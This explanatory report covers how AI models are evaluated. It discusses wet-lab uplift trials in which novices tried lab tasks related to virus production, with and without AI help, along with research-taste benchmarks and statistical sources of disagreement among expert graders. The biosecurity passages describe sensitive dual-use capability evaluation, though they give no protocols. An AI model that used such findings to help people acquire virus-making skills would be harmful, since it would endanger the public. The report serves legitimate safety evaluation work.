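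When translations into English are close in quality, evaluators can ask translators and readers about what each group can judge. Translators can mark where the meaning has changed and say whether they would defend the change, while readers who don't know the original choose the version they would rather keep reading. Evaluators should keep the two results separate, because a combined score would hide cases where readers love a page that translators consider unfaithful, and a publisher needs to know about those.

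## Testing laboratory technique by doing the work

Unlike a translation, laboratory work has a result that evaluators can measure, such as how many cells survive. Getting that result takes weeks and an equipped laboratory, so most tests use written questions instead.

A written question about bench work is only a proxy for the work because, as in a written medical case, somebody else has already noticed the problem. A beginner with a flask of dying cells may not know that anything is wrong, let alone what to ask. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Unlike an expert, though, a beginner often can't spot a bad answer and ask a better question.

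Some newer tests resemble laboratory work more closely without requiring a person to do it. In these tests, a model receives raw data, chooses the next experiment, or connects to real equipment.

### Reading raw results

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. It has 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret images and instrument readings, some of them ambiguous, from real experiments. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%.

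In one task, Astra had to count the bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. Because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out, scoring only the total would have overstated how accurately Astra identified colonies.

### Choosing the next experiment

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well AI agents decide what to do next, a skill that experienced scientists find hard to explain. Their company, Gamow Labs, built 20 tasks from the records of real laboratories. In each task, an agent sees the information the scientists had at a decision point, but not what they concluded or did. The agent commits to a next step, which is graded against the laboratory's decision using a rubric of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

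GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested did better at identifying what something was (47%) than at choosing or ranking options (21%). No agent met any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

The researchers then chose five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to the relevant evidence without giving the answer. With these hints, Astra got all five right. On one task, the hint was to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the effect, and Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

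Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints worked much like the circles Heimer Carlson drew on the pictures of chicks. But whoever wrote the hints already knew the answers, and knowing where to look is a large part of the skill.

The scores are also low partly because the company reworked any task that a model solved too easily. It sells tasks of this kind, so it benefits from showing that models need them. The rubric also rewards the choices of one laboratory, though other good biologists might have chosen differently. Giving the same records to biologists from other laboratories would show how much they disagree.

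### Connecting a model to real equipment

In AI Scientists' Last Exam, a test from an international group of laboratories, seven models proposed recipes, and machines in two automated laboratories mixed and measured them. The models then used the results to plan the next round. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at finding good recipes in simulation but only 16.46 on real equipment.

In some runs, the equipment began dispensing slightly wrong amounts without warning. A good technician would sense that something was wrong. Claude retested an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept mixing old data with new and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of discrepancy, attributed it to noise and never recovered.

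The experiments were simple chemistry, such as matching a colour, and machines did all the handling. Even so, the gap between simulation and reality is a reason to be careful with simulated tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a laboratory workflow on its own.

Models can also do well when their ideas are tested in real experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes proposed by GPT-5 made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. But none of these tests shows what happens when an untrained person carries out a model's advice by hand.

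### The Active Site trial

An *uplift study* compares people who have AI help with people who don't. The largest one in a biology laboratory is a trial that Hong and colleagues ran in summer 2025 for the nonprofit Active Site. They tested whether language models could help beginners learn skills that someone might misuse to make a virus.

The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

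The five tasks were measuring small volumes accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

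The participants knew which group they were in, but the people assessing their work didn't. Two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups together before staff measured the samples. Instruments counted living cells and checked the DNA, so nobody had to judge how competent a participant looked.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
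| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

On the main outcome, the core sequence, the groups differed by one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The difference in cell culture was close to statistical significance for the whole sample (P = 0.059) and reached it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

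Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. But the completion rate was also higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

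The models of mid-2025 probably helped a little. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants would complete the core sequence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

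| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is to learn, like the surgeons who left out half the steps when they taught a procedure. They mainly misjudged beginners rather than AI. They expected models to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters expected models to double it. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

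The institute had also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. Asking about such results in advance is a good habit because it makes unwelcome findings harder to explain away.

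### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found far more uplift in a study done entirely on computers. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio:

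odds ratio = [accuracy with models / (1 − accuracy with models)] / [accuracy without / (1 − accuracy without)]

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often, which is still a big improvement. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, these novices also beat experts who had only the internet.

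Both studies included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. A novice taking a test on a computer can submit the model's answer as is, but in the laboratory they have to carry it out. Many novices would have scored higher on the computer tests if they had submitted the model's answers. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the best model working alone scored 0.605, compared with 0.422 for novices using models.

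A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory falls between the two. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had the internet alone. Everyone had two attempts and got help from an expert when they were stuck. Four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the other group completed every step.

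A laboratory instrument detected the protein in only three and two of those samples, respectively. In each group, then, one person seemed to do everything right but produced no detectable protein. The study is far too small to measure uplift, as its researchers say, but it shows why evaluators should test the product as well as watch the work. It also found that an earlier version of the assistant, which could see and talk, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one, a problem no written test would have revealed.

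### Was tacit knowledge the barrier?

Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation for the gap between results on the computer and results at the bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, which are partly somatic knowledge, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though people who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

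The cell-culture results are a problem for this explanation. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for another cause in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first have to work out which pieces of DNA to join and how, a puzzle that needs no manual skill.

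Only 29 of the 60 people who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. According to the notebooks, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the handwork had looked like the main obstacle.

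| | Started with | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count of correct choices | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| People with a workable plan | 29 | 12 | 41% |

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who solved the puzzle may also have been better with their hands. Still, about half of the 60 could not have succeeded however good their technique was, and the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice. Choosing pieces of DNA takes explicit knowledge, and anyone can check the choice on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

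Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that people use one term for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping things sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol in order | Weeks to months |
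| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Solving problems that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They accept that expert judgment takes years to acquire, but think an attacker may not need it. They base the estimates on their own experience, about 60 years in total. The trial supports the first row, because many people learned cell culture in a few weeks without a teacher. The article's other evidence, such as the number of biology graduates and of school pupils who do laboratory projects, is weaker because most of those people had supervision.

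There is still a good case that a lack of laboratory skill is a real barrier. Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that it often stops an untrained person more than a lack of knowledge does. In the Active Site trial, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed or ran out of time. Around 94% of participants didn't complete the core sequence, even though the organisers had divided the project into tasks, supplied the materials and set up the laboratory. Someone working alone would have to do all of that and then join the steps together.

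Trained scientists seem to face a similar limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Bad advice and missing experience are also hard to separate. An experienced biologist would have noticed that some of the models' suggestions made no sense. When an experiment failed, a novice couldn't tell whether the plan or their technique was at fault. This kind of troubleshooting is near the bottom of SecureBio's table, among the skills that take longest to learn. Better models would avoid many of the errors and might also help with troubleshooting, but they can only diagnose what the novice notices and reports.

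The reanalysis shows that the trial can't support the strong claim that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped the participants. It doesn't show that they would have succeeded with better advice. A new trial could distinguish bad plans from poor execution by giving some participants a plan that experts have checked. If most of them still failed, the barrier would be carrying out the plan.

No newer trial of this kind seems to have come out, and Rodriguez and colleagues still say only that future studies might find greater uplift from current models. The forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

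### Designing the next trial

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five criteria for a task. It should be safe even when people make mistakes, represent a realistic threat, and be measured objectively. It should also be too hard for most people without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. It should be divided into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one.

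The Active Site trial shows what can go wrong with the last two. Its core sequence was so hard that almost no one in either group finished it, and participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding at cell culture. The trial had a milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive through one transfer instead of three, but most milestones came late. The detailed record of steps was more informative. A future trial could give everyone a fresh starting point for each segment, so that an early failure doesn't hide what a person could do later.

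Objective criteria sometimes need changing too. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success after the trial had ended, because the original threshold was unrealistic given the materials supplied. They did this before anyone doing the analysis knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a threshold that favoured one side.

The low success rate also ruined the calculation of how many people the trial needed. If p and q are the success rates in the two groups, a common approximation is

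people per group = 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 18.8% to 40.4% (what the researchers planned for) | about 73 |
| 55.3% to 68.8% (the difference seen in cell culture) | about 220 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% (double the internet group's actual rate) | about 350 |

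The trial had enough people to detect the effect its planners expected, but it would have needed about 700 to detect a doubling reliably. A larger pilot study could have revealed how hard the tasks were. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend giving up on statistical significance in favour of detailed observation. That makes sense for finding out how AI helps or misleads people. It is less useful to a developer who has to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because closely observing ten people can't show how often novices succeed.

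Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 700 people would cost nearly $9 million, though the real figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed. For comparison, METR estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. METR says staff are harder to find than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

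Trials like this also take too long to run before every release, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on every model. This plan works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model.

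Future trials may also need a different comparison group, because as AI becomes part of ordinary work, comparing against a group without it reveals less about what a new model adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone AI help but randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The task was to make a piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory trial could use the same design, perhaps with a small group that has only the internet, to show how far current models have advanced beyond those of 2025.

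## Research judgment scored by preference and by result

*Research taste* is the sense of which work is worth doing, and experienced researchers can seldom reduce it to rules. Two tests of it came out about two months apart in 2026, with results that seem to conflict. The best model fell well short of experienced researchers on TASTE, which scores a model by whether it agrees with them, but beat the experts on TasteVal, which scores a model by how well its experiments turn out.

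### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers judging each set of three.

Each researcher first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence in that score as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, much as in the IDEA protocol. Afterwards each researcher revised their scores and confidence ratings, without having to agree with their partner.

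To test whether the preferences were meaningful, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, combines the effects of discussion and a filter for strong confidence. After discussion, overall agreement among the researchers fell slightly. Agreement rose only for the judgments they still felt sure about, so discussion may have helped mainly by showing them which of their opinions to doubt. That nine-point rise could be luck, because the strong-confidence figures rest on fewer than 80 comparisons at each stage.

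### Insight or conformity?

The comparison with the other pair rules out the simplest kind of conformity, because giving in to a partner doesn't bring anyone into closer agreement with two people who weren't there.

The 129 recorded disagreements also include some direct evidence of insight. In about a third of them, the main cause was that one researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work, all of which conversation can fix. Averaging the partners' first scores gave 57% agreement, no better than the 59% for confident researchers before they talked, so pooling two opinions doesn't explain the rise.

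However, discussion may have moved both pairs towards opinions that are easy to defend aloud. A researcher with a sound hunch but no argument for it could be overruled in either pair, which is a particular risk when the skill is tacit. The pairs could still agree with each other if this happened in both, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

### What the filters leave

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them far more pairs. They kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 8,500 cross-question comparisons they could check passed both filters. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that qualified, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

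Agreement on these pairs of proposals was 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the calculation takes a score for each proposal from someone in the other pair of researchers, possibly a different person each time, and checks whether the order matches. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

Dropping cases on which experts agree no better than chance is reasonable, because those cases have no stable answer to score against, but it leaves TASTE mostly with pairs in which one proposal is clearly better. A research manager mostly chooses among several decent proposals, so a model could get every pair right and still be no help with a close decision. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't rank proposals two points apart is unlikely to do well when they are nearly equal.

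The filters also selected for certain researchers. Three of the ten supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. These three may have known the most, or they may just have been more willing to call their confidence strong.

### How the models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, with 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, with 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking means very little. The instructions also affected scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own.

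Fable 5's errors apparently came partly from favouring whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although its instructions, like the researchers' own, said not to focus on that. It got 69% of the pairs from different questions right, but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, its score on those 18 pairs rose to 47%.

The gap between models (60%) and people (77%) is also less certain than it appears. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those four, agreement among the researchers falls to 70% and Fable 5's score rises to 62%. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

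Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare proposals by people with proposals by a model, this time without discussion or confidence ratings. The two kinds of proposal each won about half the time. But the reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in quality.

### Letting the experiment decide

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a research problem and measured how much progress they made through experiments. The test has eight tasks from AI development, which the researchers keep secret so that models can't train on them. They published one other task that they had not used in the test. In it, the model gets a large pool of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick the 10% that best trains a small language model.

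A model with poor taste could do well on such a task by being a good programmer, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets their results but never writes code. The Coder runs the experiments and reports back without offering advice. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. The split doesn't seem to hurt performance, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it filled both roles itself.

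Each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. Since two runs rarely finish with the same score, the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach that score / hours the model needed to reach it

Suppose the expert works for 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its own 40 hours with a lower score than the expert, and the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

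The expert baseline came from 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert. But some experts may have struggled with the format. An automated check rejected about six experiments in each of the best expert runs, mostly because the descriptions were too vague, compared with one experiment for every two runs by the leading model. Rejected experiments used no computing time.

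Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because multipliers varied widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. It led mostly because of its speed. Its final score was 1.14 on a scale where a crude first solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

### How far the TasteVal result reaches

These tasks suit a model that learns by trial and error. Scoring gives a clear number, typically takes less than ten minutes, and needs only a single chip. Real research often lacks such a number. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts also never tried the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against them.

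The human experts still had one clear advantage. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Neither the experts' solutions nor the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature.

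Most importantly, TasteVal supplies the problem. Somebody has already decided that it is worth solving, which is much of what people mean by taste.

### Why the two results are compatible

A model that is bad at choosing between written proposals can still be good at improving a solution step by step. TASTE gives the model no feedback, while TasteVal gives it a score after almost every experiment, so it loses only a few hours to a poor first idea. The leading models also differed, since TASTE came out too early to include Opus 5.5.

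But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because seven models took both tests:

| Model | TASTE accuracy | TasteVal compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 0.12 |

Opus 5 did no better than guessing on TASTE but roughly matched the best experts on TasteVal. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.07, but the TASTE scores are too noisy to rank these models reliably, so the low correlation doesn't show that the skills are unrelated.

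TASTE and TasteVal also define success differently. TASTE treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points each time it was right and they were wrong. Of the two, only TasteVal can show that a model's judgment has surpassed the researchers'.

### Do preferences predict results?

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average scores for effectiveness:

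| Source of idea | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Reviewers who had read only the proposals rated the model's ideas clearly above the experts'. Once they could see results, that lead disappeared, and the experts' small lead afterwards was not statistically significant. Preferences for untested proposals can therefore be systematically wrong, at least for proposals from a model, the only kind in TASTE.

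Experts can also do badly when the question has a factual answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked 25 experts which of two published ideas had performed better on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained system was right 64.4% of the time, far more often than the experts. So researchers may agree with each other 77% of the time but be right much less often about which work will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) adds 11,488 pairs labeled with results from public leaderboards. But both collections draw on published work, so they probably leave out most ideas that failed.

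A third option is to compare proposals with what a field goes on to publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This standard favors popular ideas, since a brilliant idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked, although those experts also had no results to judge by.

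Scoring research judgment by results still requires judgment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose small experiments, set a threshold for success in advance, and rank their proposals. Fresh instances of two of those models then carried out the experiments, including those ranked last, without seeing the forecasts or rankings. Four proposals tested the same idea, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Counting passes would have penalised the more demanding proposal. Kanke still needed a panel, made up of three language models, to judge which experiments had been valuable. The proposers' first choices matched the panel's favourite more often than random picks would, but there was no evidence that they matched it more often than the first experiment each proposer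 had written down.

### When a result can replace an opinion

Results should replace expert opinion when they measure what the decision is about and arrive before anyone has to make it. Choosing training data for a small model and choosing how to feed a flask of cells both meet these conditions. Evaluators also have to try some of the options that experts would reject, because those options, like the biologist's discarded flasks, otherwise provide no feedback.

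In much of AI safety research, results won't come in time to help choose between proposals. A proposal may be about detecting deception in systems that don't exist yet, but the team has to choose its next project this month. Even years later, if a safeguard works, nobody sees the accident it prevented. In these cases, expert preference is the best standard available, and careful procedures like TASTE's are worth the effort.

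Evaluators can still test the panel on shorter projects by recording its preferences among proposals that would take a few weeks, carrying out a random sample, and checking whether the ones it preferred did better. If they didn't, evaluators would have little reason to trust the panel's preferences about work that takes years. A good record on short projects would be encouraging, but the panel might still misjudge long ones, where it has never had feedback.

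## Where disagreement among experts comes from

Evaluators who score a model against a panel of experts need to know why the experts disagree. A physician who misread a reply can read it again and correct her verdict. But rereading won't help when two physicians disagree because they have different ideas of good medicine, and an evaluator who marks one verdict as correct is then choosing one of those ideas over the other.

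### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose two physicians grade a model's reply to the parent of a feverish baby on the criterion "gives safe advice". One passes it and the other fails it. There are at least five possible reasons:

- **A slip:** one physician skipped the line about when to call an ambulance.
- **Unclear instructions:** one thinks "safe" covers only what the reply says, while the other also counts what it leaves out.
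- **Missing information:** the parent didn't give the baby's age, so one physician pictured a newborn and the other a two-year-old.
- **Differing severity:** one fails replies for small faults that the other forgives, whatever the case.
- **Different standards:** one belongs to a school that sends every feverish baby to hospital, and the other to a school that tries to avoid unnecessary visits.

These causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts them into problems with the data, the task and the annotators, and points out that people with different backgrounds read ambiguous material in systematically different ways.

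### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes three kinds of unwanted variation in judgment. *Level noise* is a difference in average severity, as when one judge gives longer prison sentences than another. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgments of the same case, perhaps because she is tired. *Pattern noise* comes from people reacting differently to particular cases. A judge who is lenient overall may still be harsher than her colleagues on repeat offenders. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.5 years.

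Slips are occasion noise, and differences in how severely experts judge are level noise. Different standards mostly produce pattern noise, because they matter in some cases and not in others. Unclear instructions and missing information can produce any of the three. For example, if the meaning of "safe" is unclear, a physician who always reads it strictly adds level noise, and one who reads it differently from day to day adds occasion noise.

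Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formulas, which count occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

If level noise is 3 points and pattern noise is 4, total noise is √(9 + 16) = 5. Training all the judges to be equally strict would remove the level noise, but total noise would only fall to 4. Bias is the error that all the judges share.

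The word "noise" implies that the variation is a fault. That is reasonable for prison sentences, which shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. It is less obvious for translators, since Sibony and Sunstein themselves say that pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes.

Evaluators can measure occasion noise by asking the same person to judge the same case twice. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which surgeons gave opinions on the same cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least 20% of the responses changed. Because individual surgeons changed their opinions this often, rival schools of thought can't fully explain why surgeons disagree with each other.

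### Splitting the variation in scores

*Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. In the simplest design, every rater scores every item once. Suppose three translators score four pages out of 10:

| | Translator A | Translator B | Translator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Page 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
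| Page 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Page 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Average** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Page 3 averages 5, and A usually scores a point below the others, so we expect A to give it a 4. A gave it a 3, which leaves −1 unexplained. The squares of all twelve leftovers add up to 6. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a residual variance of 1.

The page averages have a variance of 3.33, which includes some leftover variation that averaging three scores didn't remove. Subtracting 1/3 for this gives 3. Similarly, the translators' averages have a variance of 1, and subtracting 1/4 gives 0.75.

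| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Page (differences in quality the translators agree on) | 3.00 | 63% |
| Translator (level noise) | 0.75 | 16% |
| Residual (pattern and occasion noise) | 1.00 | 21% |

The reliability of the scores depends on how they are used. If they are used to rank pages, a translator's strictness doesn't affect the ranking as long as she scores every page, so the reliability of one translator's scores is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If a page has to score 6 to pass, strictness matters too, and reliability falls to 3 / (3 + 0.75 + 1) = 0.63.

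The residual can't show whether B preferred page 2 because of his taste or because he was distracted when he read page 1. To find out, the translators would have to score the pages again. If each translator's scores for the same page had a variance of 0.4 between readings, stable preferences would account for the other 0.6.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the method to language-model judges, using simulated scores from three models, each with four wordings of the same instructions. A single model with a single wording seemed very consistent when it rescored the same answers, with a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But its reliability was only 0.74 once the calculation allowed for differences between models and wordings. Running it five times raised this to 0.78, whereas one run each from two models with two wordings gave 0.88. Real judges may give different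 figures, but the example shows why a judge's agreement with itself is weak evidence of reliability.

### What explains the physicians' disagreements?

Borgohain and Mariathas did a similar analysis of the 60,896 HealthBench judgments, in which 186 physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Each case was one reply judged on one criterion. These are the sources of variation in their verdicts:

| Source | Share of variance |
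|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Rubric criterion | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion had a much larger effect on whether a reply passed than on whether physicians disagreed.

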